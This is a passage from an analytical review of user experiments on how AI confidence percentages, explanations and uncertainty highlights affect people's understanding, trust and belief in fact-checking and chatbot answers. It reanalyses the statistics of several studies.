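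Both results are reasons to distinguish how well people feel they understand something from how well they do when tested on it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) shows how weakly the two can be related. Its participants saw explanations of an AI's decisions, some of them deliberately made incorrect, and then predicted what the AI would decide. With fully correct explanations, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With explanations that were only 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although their predictions were much worse. Across participants, five ratings of the explanations correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with the accuracy of the predictions (0.24 at most). People may therefore learn very little from an explanation that they find satisfying, complete and easy to understand.

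Many studies measure only whether people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to explain an AI's output, with and without a written explanation from a language model. The written explanation raised perceived understanding and perceived trust, but this doesn't show whether people could read the charts correctly afterwards. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites earlier findings that people can misinterpret even explanations they find highly comprehensible, and that simplified explanations can make them overestimate how well they understand a model.

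A percentage is about as simple as an explanation can get, so people may well make this kind of mistake with it. In the invented coffee example, Ana found her score of 20% perfectly clear but misread it. Researchers could easily test for this by showing people an answer marked "85%" and asking how many of 100 such answers they would expect to be correct, or by having them pick the number's meaning from a list. Neither of the next two experiments, in which people had to decide what to do with an AI's answer, reports such a test. They do show whether people made better decisions, but that is a less direct test of understanding.

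### What the number leaves unexplained

Even a reader who interprets a percentage correctly learns only the system's confidence level, not the reasons for it. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) points out that confidence scores come from a model's internal calculations and don't imply that the model can identify why it might be wrong. Suppose an AI fact-checker marks two claims "False, 60%". It found two good studies that disagree about the first claim, and only one web page, from 2009, about the second. A careful reader would compare the studies for the first claim and look for newer evidence on the second, but the identical labels don't show which is needed.

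In the windmill experiment, Warren and colleagues tested the effect of adding explanations to the verdict and percentage. Each participant assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Everyone saw the verdict, the percentage and two boxes they could click to read the evidence. One group of 69 also got a sentence that only repeated the verdict and percentage. Another 69 people also got an explanation of the verdict, and the remaining 70 got an explanation of the system's uncertainty. Participants then had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

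The researchers made this choice because of a pilot study. They had originally asked whether each claim was true or false, but the first three volunteers mostly read the evidence and ignored the AI. Changing the question made people think about the system. It also means the experiment measured whether they accepted the verdict, not what they believed about the claim.

For the windmill claim, the explanation of the verdict was that a meme had distorted a quotation, and that according to the original, a windmill on a good site could generate as much energy within three years as was used to build it. The explanation of the uncertainty instead listed phrases from the evidence that had raised or lowered the system's certainty. It listed a headline denying the claim as a reason to think the claim false, and words from the middle of the same headline as a reason to think it true. Some participants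 found these explanations hard to follow, and one called some of them "very contradictory and confused".

| | Percentage only | With explanation of the verdict | With explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Average usefulness rating (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |
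| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People liked the explanations but didn't make better choices with them. A choice counted as good if the person used a correct prediction or didn't use a wrong one. The percentage-only group chose well 69% of the time, the group with verdict explanations 68%, and the group with uncertainty explanations 70%. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they used the AI's prediction. People rated the verdict explanations significantly more useful than the percentage alone, but these ratings are somewhat suspect because the percentage-only group gave 4.70 out of 7 to an "explanation" that only repeated what was already on the screen.

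The groups probably did equally well because they could all draw on the evidence. People who had only the percentage opened more of the evidence, and nearly all of those who described how they made their decisions mentioned it. The others could often rely on an explanation that summarised it. If the evidence had been harder to reach, the percentage-only group might have done worse. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28% of people clicked when they had to follow a link to another website to read the evidence.

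The percentage itself had a modest influence on decisions. After each decision, participants ticked the kinds of information they had used. The percentage-only group ticked the AI's certainty for 35% of decisions and the evidence for 68%. The number still clearly affected them, since they used 64% of the predictions with a certainty above 50% and only 44% of those below. Several wrote that a low number had made them more sceptical.

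However, being more sceptical of low percentages couldn't improve participants' choices, because Warren and colleagues had selected the claims so that the system was right equally often at high and low certainty. The same habit would have helped if the percentage had been calibrated. Every group saw the percentage, so the experiment can't show what it adds to a verdict. Participants used it as a hint about when to be careful, then turned to the evidence or the explanation to find out what was wrong. Such a hint is useful, but it gives people much less than an understanding of the system's decision.

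### One score or many

One possible remedy is to score each part of an answer separately, so that readers can see where the uncertainty lies. The 17-year-old in the chatbot interviews suggested that the chatbot put the parts that needed checking in bold. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested the idea on 192 Americans, most of them with university degrees and none in medical jobs. One group saw no score, so the experiment can also show what a single percentage adds.

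Participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could click on links in the answers or search the web. The answers were identical in all four groups of 48 people, and only the display of uncertainty differed:

- The first group saw none.
- The second saw one percentage for the whole answer, which the model had supplied on request, as a bar with a red section that grew with the uncertainty.
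- For the third, a diagram split the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- For the fourth, the words of the answer had a darker red background the less probable they had been when the model wrote them, and pointing at a word brought up its percentage.

| | No score | Whole answer | Each argument | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
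| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

The single percentage changed very little. People who saw it were slightly less confident in their own answers, but they didn't differ significantly from the no-score group in how often they agreed with the AI, clicked on links, searched the web or answered correctly. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how transparent they found the system, which is a measure of how well they felt they understood it. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed small effects, but a large improvement in understanding should have shown up in some of these measures.

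There is one hint that the percentage helped people choose which answers to check. Those who saw it reported searching the web for roughly 40% of the questions the AI had answered correctly and just over 50% of those it had got wrong. But the no-score group showed a similar, though not significant, difference (48% and 57%), so people may simply have noticed that some answers looked odd.

Scores for each argument had a larger effect, and it was to make people check less. People who saw the diagram clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the no-score group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The drop in searches is less certain, because the odds ratio in the paper implies a smaller one. They also reported relying on the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If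 so, it should have helped them to spot wrong answers, but their accuracy was no better than anyone else's. They may instead have assumed, like the 23-year-old in the chatbot interviews, that a system which displays its confidence has already done the checking. One person who saw the diagram said they didn't verify because the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

Colouring individual words made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right (89%, compared with 83% in the no-score group) or wrong (57%, compared with 52%). Some participants found that the red words showed them what to check, while others dismissed them as "visual noise". Word probabilities are also easy to misinterpret. A model may give a word a low probability only because several synonyms would have fitted equally well, so a dark red word isn't necessarily part of a doubtful claim.

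The experiment can't isolate the effect of the displays' level of detail, because Villavicencio and colleagues calculated the scores differently for each display and showed them in different formats, as a diagram, a bar or coloured text. They also left the model's overconfidence uncorrected, to reflect what people would see in practice. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers. Others had a more basic complaint. One said, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined".

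## Whether a percentage raises trust in the system

Tang and colleagues base their claim about trust on Chien and colleagues' study of XFlag, the fake-news detector. Chien and colleagues report in their abstract that XFlag helped people understand the system's goals, follow the reasons for its decisions and predict its uncertainty, with little extra mental effort. They don't mention percentages or a gain in trust there.

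### What XFlag tested

XFlag has three parts. A neural network classifies a news article as fake or real. A second procedure works backwards through the network to calculate how much each part of the input contributed to the result. Most people couldn't make sense of these numbers, so the interface presents them following a framework from US Army research. Under this framework, a system should help users see its goal, the reasons for its decisions, and how uncertain it is.

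*XFlag* (Yang, 2022), a master's thesis on the same system, compared this display with bare "black box" predictions in online user studies. Yang measured trust and its calibration and reported each in a separate results section, but the abstract again mentions gains only in transparency and understanding. Researchers usually put their main positive findings in the abstract, so Yang probably didn't find a notable gain in trust.

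Even if trust did rise, it would be hard to attribute the rise to a percentage, because XFlag's users got a verdict, the reasons for it and a sense of the system's uncertainty all at once. Tang and colleagues raise this problem about a study by Horne and colleagues, in which explanations had a positive effect on how people perceived reliability but the role of the exact trustworthiness score remained unclear. Tang and colleagues also claim that percentages help people understand decisions, and the same problem applies, since the two abstracts report better understanding only for all the features together.

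A later test of a similar package found no general gain in trust. *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection* (Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector with confidence scores, visual explanations and details about potentially misleading content. The researchers reviewed 57 earlier papers and showed mock-ups to a focus group of eight before building working prototypes. They compared these prototypes with a version that gave no explanations in an online experiment with 344 people.

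The added features alone did not make people trust the detector more or find it easier to use. Sometimes they made people less certain and less likely to agree with its classification. Older participants had more trouble understanding and using the tool. But Bezzaoui and colleagues cite earlier work in which tailored explanations raised trust, so the result may depend on the design.

### A direct test with 5,151 people

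The chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues comes much closer to isolating the percentage. In June 2025, they showed 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. Each person saw one of six versions:

- the answer with no indicator
- a label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
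- icons for the answer's sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as a remark that plant experts agree.

The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or dosing labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half the versions of each answer were wrong. The wrong plant advice was to water every day, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. Warren and colleagues paired the confidence levels with both right and wrong answers, so 85% was no sign that an answer was correct.

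After at least 30 seconds with the screenshot, participants rated the chatbot on four five-point scales. Percentages did poorly:

| Rating | Result for percentages |
|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's responses | Lowest of the indicators; significantly below confidence labels (d = 0.132) and source icons (d = 0.157) |
| Accuracy of the response | 3.66, against 3.79 for source icons; not a significant difference |
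| Enough information to evaluate the response | No significant difference reported |
| Overall impression of the chatbot | Significantly below source icons (d = 0.176) |

Warren and colleagues don't report a significant difference between percentages and no indicator on any of the four scales. Confidence labels and source icons didn't raise trust significantly compared with no indicator either.

The letter d stands for the difference between two groups' average ratings, divided by the typical spread of the ratings (their standard deviation):

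$$d = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{s}$$

A d of 0.132 is very small. Suppose someone picks one person at random from the group with confidence labels and one from the group with percentages. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the person who saw the label will report more trust about 54% of the time, when a coin flip would give 50%. The type of indicator explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. (Warren and colleagues rank confidence labels first for trust and source icons second, but their effect sizes suggest the reverse, since source icons were further ahead of percentages.)

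Percentages made trust slightly lower than two of the alternatives did, which would hardly matter to a designer who had good reasons to show a number. The finding matters more as evidence against the claim that percentages notably *increase* trust. The paper's statistics imply that about 1,030 people saw a percentage and about 520 saw no indicator. With groups of that size and a correction for multiple comparisons, a difference would have to reach a d of about 0.15 to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. But the percentage group had the lowest average trust, so it is very unlikely that the experiment missed a notable increase, at least for people seeing a single answer.

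The other ratings followed a similar pattern. People rated source icons combined with a sentence about confidence highest for giving them enough information to evaluate the answer, with an average of 3.50 out of 5. The chat bubble, which gave only a confidence level, averaged 3.34. That difference is also small (d = 0.14), but it makes sense because only the source icons gave readers something to check.

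The topic affected trust more than the confidence indicator did. People trusted the gardening answer more than the medical one (d = 0.254). Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for the medical question, but their tests don't support this very well, since the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

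### After people learned the right answer

Participants had great difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 out of 5 and that of incorrect ones 3.63, and their trust in the two differed even less (d = 0.084). Warren and colleagues then told them whether the chatbot had been right and asked again about their trust and overall impression.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on either rating. The correctness of the answer had a very large effect on both, with a d of 1.935 for trust, and explained almost half of the variation in trust. A randomly picked person who had learned that the answer was right would report more trust than a randomly picked person who had learned that it was wrong about 91% of the time.

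Before they learned the truth, people also rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale). These averages combine all four ways of showing confidence, but Warren and colleagues found no significant sign that the gap depended on the format. If percentages followed the general pattern, showing a confidence 55 percentage points higher raised the accuracy rating by about 0.15 points. High confidence did not significantly affect whether people felt they had enough information.

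Across right and wrong answers combined, trust also fell more after a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41 points). The size of this gap depended significantly on whether the answer was correct. On average, trust fell by 1.42 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. Warren and colleagues conclude that people may judge a confident error especially harshly because it breaks an expectation that the indicator created.

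This is plausible, and it fits what their interviewees predicted. Asked to imagine a wrong answer marked as high confidence, a 17-year-old said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." But people who saw high confidence viewed the answer more favourably to begin with, so their trust had further to fall, which may explain some of the larger drop. To find out whether they punished the chatbot more, one would have to compare the groups' final trust after a wrong answer, not only the change in their trust.

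The effect was also small (d = 0.11) and was measured across all the confidence formats combined, not for percentages alone. Most of the loss of trust came from the error itself. People trusted a chatbot much less after it gave the wrong dose, even if it had expressed low confidence.

### Showing the doubt or hiding it

A system that can estimate which parts of its answer are doubtful could use those estimates to change the answer instead of showing them. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared these options in a study of 148 employees of their own company, IBM, in 22 countries.

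Participants imagined that they were journalists writing about little-known people, using biographies written by ChatGPT. The biographies contained 34 facts on average, of which 43% were wrong. Human checkers had labelled every fact as correct or incorrect, and Do and Geyer used these labels to produce five versions. One group saw the original text. Two others saw it with coloured highlights, on the doubtful parts for one group and on the reliable parts for the other. A fourth group saw an ellipsis in square brackets in place of the doubtful parts. The fifth saw vaguer statements in their place. For example, a move to Paris in 1950 became a move to another country in the 1950s.

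Each participant read four biographies. After each one, they used the biography and a link to Wikipedia to judge whether a statement about the person was correct. At the end, they rated the AI's ability, honesty and good intentions. Do and Geyer combined these ratings into a trust score.

| Version | Trust (1 to 5) | Perceived correctness (1 to 5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
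| Original text | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% |

Both ways of hiding the doubtful parts raised trust significantly above the other three versions, while highlighting them did not change trust. No version made people feel that they understood the AI significantly better, or made them significantly more willing to use it. Do and Geyer suggest that four biographies may be too few to make people want to use a system.

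Participants trusted the two versions that hid doubtful material more because those versions gave better answers. The false statements had been removed, and participants rated the texts as more correct. The higher trust therefore doesn't show that people prefer not to know about errors. The comparison between the highlighted and original texts is more relevant to truthfulness percentages, because these had the same content and differed only in whether they showed the AI's doubts. Trust was almost identical, at 3.23 and 3.22, but with only 27 to 33 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

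None of the five versions included a percentage, but Do and Geyer describe an earlier study, by Do and other colleagues, that compared highlights with numerical scores attached to phrases or single terms. People trusted and preferred a version that coloured every phrase according to how factual it was, and highlighting also increased trust compared with plain text. This conflicts with the later result. Perhaps colouring every phrase reassures people about the reliable parts while warning them about the others, though highlighting only the reliable parts didn't help much in the later experiment either. The proportion of errors may also matter, because when 43% of the facts in a text are wrong, accurate highlighting mainly shows readers how unreliable the text is.

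### Why the results differ

A percentage can appear to raise or lower trust depending on what a study compares it with. Yang compared XFlag's display with a bare prediction. Warren and colleagues compared percentages with labels and sources as well as with no indicator. Readers could easily trust a percentage more than a bare verdict in one study and less than a list of sources in another, and the two results wouldn't conflict. Of these experiments, only Warren and colleagues' clearly compares a percentage with the same screen without it, and there the percentage didn't raise trust.

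Explanations may also hide the effect of the percentage. Do and Geyer cite work by Vössing and colleagues in which trust rose when an AI system gave information about its reasoning and fell when it gave information about its uncertainty. A fact-checker that shows both could therefore gain trust because of its explanations, despite the percentage. A researcher who compared this display with a verdict alone might well attribute the gain to the percentage, because it is the most visible part of the screen.

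High and low scores may also have cancelled each other out in the group averages. Roughly half of the people who saw a percentage in the experiment by Warren and colleagues saw 30%, which may have lowered their trust about as much as 85% raised other people's. If so, percentages would raise average trust in a study where the AI was mostly confident and lower it in one where the AI was mostly unsure. Such cancelling could explain why trust was no higher with percentages than with no indicator, but not why it was lower than with confidence labels, since roughly half of those labels also signalled low confidence.

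This may be because 85% draws attention to the remaining 15% of doubt more than "high confidence" does. That would bother anyone who, like the 17-year-old in the interviews, wants 100% for a question about health. A low percentage may also seem worse than the word "low", which could cover anything from 10% to 45%. Warren and colleagues don't test these explanations, and the difference is so small that any of several minor features of the screens could have caused it.

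Repeated use could change the result in either direction. Participants in this experiment saw one static screenshot and had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to study the number. Someone who uses a fact-checker every day can learn how accurate its percentages are. If 17 of the first 20 answers marked 85% prove correct, the user has good reason to trust the next one. If only ten do, the user may stop trusting both the answers and the percentages. Participants reacted strongly to learning the right answer, which suggests that such experience would soon outweigh any first impression of the display. But people often never find out whether an answer was right, and then the first impression may last.

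### Higher trust and warranted trust

Raising trust is good only if that trust is warranted. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the system's answers are, and a percentage can improve this match without raising average trust.

Suppose that a chatbot gives two kinds of answer in equal numbers. Of one kind, 85% are correct; of the other, only 30%. Users can't tell them apart, so they rate their trust at 3.5 out of 5 for both. The company considers two changes:

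| | Trust in answers that are 85% reliable | Trust in answers that are 30% reliable | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indicator | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| "AI-verified" badge on every answer | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Calibrated percentage | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Low average trust in a display with percentages is not necessarily a failure. The percentage helps people tell good answers from bad ones, while the badge makes them trust the bad answers more. If an experiment measured only average trust, the badge would look better and the percentage would look slightly harmful.

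This defence doesn't apply to the percentages in the chatbot experiment, because Warren and colleagues assigned 85% and 30% without regard to whether the answer was right. Anyone who trusted the 85% answers more was responding to a meaningless number. The experiment measures how people react to a percentage they have no reason to believe or doubt. It can't show how much warranted trust a calibrated percentage would add.

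Some evidence suggests that people would gain from percentages. Warren and colleagues cite studies from before language-model chatbots in which numerical confidence improved people's performance on tasks and the calibration of their trust. In the windmill experiment, people relied more on predictions with a high certainty, which suggests that they would use such numbers. These findings are a better argument for percentages than any rise in average trust would be.

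People don't always trust the most helpful display the most. *Trust It or Not* (Seo, Xiong and Lee, 2019) tested warnings on fake-news headlines. In the first experiment, people trusted a warning attributed to fact-checkers more than the others. The second experiment added a warning with a graph showing detailed results from machine-learning detection. People told fake news from real news better with this warning than with any other, but they trusted it less than the fact-checkers' warning.

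In a study by Bo and colleagues that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. In Do and Geyer's study, people who saw doubtful parts highlighted judged 66% of statements correctly, compared with 78% for those who saw the original text. They also opened the Wikipedia link for 37% of biographies, compared with 58%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if the differences are real, people may have used the highlights as a substitute for checking and used them badly.

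Hiding the doubtful parts produced the best judgements as well as the highest trust, so the extra trust was warranted in that experiment, because human checkers had identified the false statements. A deployed system would have to find them itself and would miss some. Readers would then see a tidy biography with no highlights or percentages, and they would have less reason to suspect the remaining errors than readers of the original. Do and Geyer acknowledge that factuality estimates may be wrong in practice and call for research on whether people can still judge an answer's correctness when the estimates are wrong.

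## Whether a score changes belief in a claim

Tang and colleagues call the link between percentages and opinion change unestablished, and they test it in the same paper. They registered their questions and planned analyses in advance and tested 537 Americans. Each person rated one social media post about health from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true), saw an AI assistant's assessment of it, and then rated it again.

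### A percentage compared with a plain verdict

ChatGPT-4 wrote the six posts, three about claims with scientific support and three about misconceptions. One false post recommended milk for ulcer pain because of a substance called "Lactobiosealine". One true post said that screens do no lasting harm to the eyes. The assistant was simulated, and its assessments always matched the scientific consensus.

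Some participants got a verdict: "The system predicts that the claim in this post is [true/false]." The others got a claim score: "The system predicts a [X]% probability that the claim in this post is true". The sentence also gave the probability that the claim was false, and a pie chart appeared with it. The researchers drew X at random, from 60 to 95% for true posts and from 5 to 40% for false ones.

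Everyone also saw three brief reasons. Some people saw reasons about the post's content: whether it matched scientific databases, how it was written and how emotional it was. Others saw reasons about its context: the source's reputation, the account's history, and the post's views, likes and shares.

People generally moved toward the AI's assessment, by an average of 1.76 points for true posts and 3.36 points for false ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, these shifts would be about 9 and 17 points. Tang and colleagues think the gap arose because most people already found the posts believable. Someone who starts at +7 can go up by only 3 points but down by 17. They report that 13% switched from disbelief to belief when the AI favoured "true", and 56% from belief to disbelief when it favoured "false". They don't say whether these are shares of all participants or only of those who initially disagreed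 with the AI.

The percentage made no significant difference to how far people moved:

| Outcome | Percentage compared with verdict | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change (scale from −10 to +10) | about 0.2 points less | .145 |
| Trust in the information (1 to 7) | about 0.3 points higher | .062 |
| Trust in the assistant's ability to help (1 to 7) | about 0.2 points higher | .328 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | about 0.2 points higher | .163 |
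| Enough information to verify the claim (1 to 7) | higher | .023 |
| Would use it frequently (1 to 7) | higher | .042 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the differences, so those in the table are derived from its equivalence tests, which cover the first four outcomes.

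An equivalence test checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. Tang and colleagues planned to ignore differences below 0.3 standard deviations, which is about 1 point for opinion change. They report that opinion change failed the test, so they couldn't conclude that the two displays were equally persuasive.

But they seem to have run the test with a margin of 0.3 *points*, less than a third as wide as planned. Each test produces two statistics, which should be about 7 apart with the planned margin. These statistics are 2.1 apart for opinion change and 4.7 apart for the ratings, as expected with a margin of 0.3 points on each scale. With the planned margin, opinion change would have passed the test easily (p ≈ .003).

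The experiment's evidence that a percentage adds little to a verdict's effect on belief is therefore stronger than the paper suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding percentages runs from about 0.7 points less movement in belief to about 0.4 points more. The average movement across all participants was 2.6 points. As with trust, though, the effects of confident and hesitant scores may have cancelled each other out.

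The trust result is the most favourable to percentages so far. Tang and colleagues' rank-based test narrowly missed significance, but an ordinary t-test on the same data would have given a p-value of about .03. Even so, a gain of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale (d ≈ 0.19) is small and hard to reconcile with their statement that percentages "notably" increase trust. The two significant results in the table are also weaker than they look, because the researchers compared the displays on six outcomes without correcting for multiple tests.

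The type of reason mattered even less to opinion change. People felt better informed by the reasons about content, but judging by the statistics, the average change in opinion differed between the two groups by less than a hundredth of a point. Likes and account histories were apparently as persuasive as a check against scientific databases, even though one participant wrote that the likes "didn't really mean much to me".

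One possible explanation is that people look mainly at the verdict. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether students would drop out of university, then showed them an AI's suggestion and let them revise their answer. In one task, the AI's explanation included a hidden instruction to pick the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The AI agreed with their first choice in that task, so they had little reason to read on.

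### What "more nuanced opinions" means

Tang and colleagues conclude that percentages can give people "more nuanced opinions", which could mean that people change their minds by less, end up closer to the middle of the scale, or that fewer people give extreme answers. The paper doesn't directly show any of these. People changed their ratings slightly less with percentages, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the paper gives no figures on how close final ratings were to the middle or how many people chose −10 or +10.

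Average movement is also a poor measure of nuance. If someone rates the milk post −9 and the AI then gives it a 30% probability of being true, a nuanced response would be to move up to about −4, the equivalent of 30% on this scale. An analysis of movement toward the verdict "false" would count that as 5 points in the wrong direction. Someone who saw only "false" would have no reason to move up. Percentages could therefore make opinions more moderate while appearing to make the AI less persuasive.

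The conclusion about nuance is based on a regression and on participants' comments. The regression used each person's first rating and the score to predict how much their rating moved. The registered plan was a simple correlation, but that would have ignored how much room people had to move. For true posts, a score one standard deviation higher predicted 0.156 standard deviations more movement (p = .006). For false posts, the size of the score made no detectable difference (0.024, p = .663). Tang and colleagues suggest that people may take any low score to mean "false".

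According to the paper, the regression covers only people who saw percentages, but its statistics correspond to 258 people for true posts and 279 for false ones, which is everyone in the experiment. If the analysis did include people who saw only a verdict, its result depends on what score the researchers entered for them, and the true relation could be stronger or weaker. Even people whose belief closely follows the score could end up with extreme opinions rather than nuanced ones.

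The participants' comments are more suggestive. One reported rating "very close" to the AI's numbers. Another said that 60% against 40% was "almost like a 50% 50%" and that 80% against 20% would have been more convincing. Someone who had read a post about eggs and heart health leaned toward believing it but "was not convinced it was totally true". These people clearly thought in degrees, but people who saw a plain verdict may have too, since everyone rated on a 21-point scale. Tang and colleagues also write that participants preferred the percentages, although each participant saw only one display.

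A percentage may affect how sure people feel more than which side they take. In the windmill experiment, Warren and colleagues found that people were more confident in their decisions about using the AI's prediction when its certainty was high (averaging about 5.9 out of 7) than when it was low (about 5.6). The experiment didn't measure belief in the claims.

### How far a bare verdict moves people

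All participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment saw reasons as well as a verdict or a percentage. Sergeeva and colleagues' earlier paper *Right, No Matter Why*, which used the same scale and shared some of the same researchers, tested verdicts both with and without reasons. In its experiment, 300 Americans rated ten health statements, such as "Brown sugar is healthier than white sugar", before and after seeing an AI's feedback. One group saw only a verdict, "likely to be TRUE" or "likely to be FALSE". A second group also got a poor explanation, which might be vague, support the opposite conclusion or discuss cats when the statement was about people. A third got a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

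The bare verdict moved between 43 and 67% of people toward the AI, depending on the statement. These are the averages over all ten statements:

| | Verdict alone | With a poor explanation | With a plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved toward the AI | 58% | 60% | 69% |
| Changed sides | 24% | 25% | 35% |
| Average movement (scale from −10 to +10) | 2.7 points | 2.8 points | 4.6 points |

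Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that the quality of the explanation matters much less than getting advice at all. That is true of how many people changed their belief, but less so of how much they changed it. The verdict alone shifted belief by 2.7 points, and a plausible explanation added about 2 more. Poor explanations added almost nothing, but they didn't deter people from following the advice either, even though 42% of those who saw them complained about its quality.

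Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Without an explanation, the wrong verdicts moved 55% of people on average, nearly as many as the 60% moved by correct ones. Plausible explanations made the wrong verdicts more damaging. On three of the five statements with wrong verdicts, most people were right at first that a shower doesn't sober you up, coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, and food doesn't cause type 1 diabetes. Wrong verdicts with plausible explanations turned the majority the wrong way on all three statements. Those with poor explanations did so on one, and those with no explanation on none.

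The verdict alone changed people's belief by 2.7 points, about as much as the assessments in Tang and colleagues' later experiment (2.6 points), which also included reasons and, for many participants, a percentage. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different statements, but it fits the finding that a percentage adds little to a verdict.

These results are an early baseline. In 2023, 65% of the participants had never used an AI assistant or had done so only once or twice, and people who use one every day may respond differently. Neither experiment had a group that rated the claims twice without seeing an AI's assessment, so some of the change in belief may have come from being asked again. A later study, *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, also examined the influence of other people. Its exploratory analyses suggest that an AI's assessment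 of news influenced people more than an expert's did.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that talking with an AI about a conspiracy theory reduced believers' confidence in it by 14.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 1.4 points after a chat about something unrelated. A single tailored message reduced it by 11.8 points. The bare verdict's effect of 2.7 points would be about 13 points on that scale, but people probably care much less about brown sugar than about a conspiracy theory they have just rated 81% likely to be true.

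### Why trust is a poor guide to opinion change

Sergeeva and colleagues tested whether people who trusted an AI more also changed their opinions more. If they did, researchers could measure trust instead of measuring belief twice, which is harder. The team asked participants at the end how much they had trusted the AI's information, and correlated the answers with opinion change on each statement.

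Opinion change is the second rating minus the first, so it is positive for someone who follows the verdict "true" and negative for someone who follows "false". Its correlation with trust was 0.45 for the statement that food causes type 1 diabetes, which the AI called true, and −0.48 for the statement that pink Himalayan salt is healthier than table salt, which it called false. Both mean that people who trusted the AI more moved further toward its verdict.

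The correlations between trust in the AI and opinion change average 0.30 for the bare verdict, 0.27 with poor explanations and 0.16 with plausible ones. The signs are adjusted so that a positive number always means that people who trust the AI more move further towards its verdict. Trust accounts for about 9% of the variation in opinion change at a correlation of 0.30, and less than 3% at 0.16. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people rely on their general trust in the AI when they have nothing else to judge by, but that people given a plausible explanation judge the explanation itself. They may then think the AI has made a good point even if they distrust it.

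The trust measure probably weakened the correlations too. A single question about trust had to predict ten separate changes of opinion. People who already agreed with the AI also had good reason to trust it but no need to change their opinion, so high trust can accompany little change even when trust makes people more willing to follow the AI. Still, anyone who wants to use trust ratings as a shortcut for measuring opinion change faces the same problem.

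Trust had a clearer effect in the conspiracy experiments, but people with little trust in AI also changed their minds. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI beforehand. The conversations reduced belief by about 2 points more for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the comparison group did.

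The graph warning in *Trust It or Not* was also useful even though few people trusted it highly. It used three bars, each from 0 to 100%, to show how reliable the source was and how truthful the content and pictures were. People who saw it under fake political headlines correctly judged 78.3% of the headlines inaccurate, compared with 70.1% for people who saw no warnings. Only 11.9% of those who saw the graph trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal". More people (30.6%) trusted the fact-checkers' warning that much, but it didn't significantly improve people's judgements in the same experiment.

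The graph helped people tell fake headlines from real ones, but the improvement only just reached significance (p = .048) and disappeared when they went on to judge new headlines without warnings.

This study does not show that the added detail lowered trust. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as finding "less self-reported trust" with the detailed warning, but that is true only in comparison with the fact-checkers' warning. Just 7.5% of people had high trust in the plain machine-learning warning, which had no graph. *Reliability Matters* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that detail can lower trust. It found that people trusted an AI's warnings more without explanations.

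*Trust It or Not* also tested a warning that gave the system's accuracy, "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm with 97% Accuracy". People who saw it judged 74.5% of fake headlines inaccurate, not significantly more than the 72.6% for people who saw no warnings. The paper's totals imply that about 30% had high trust in this warning, slightly more than the 25% for the same warning without the number.

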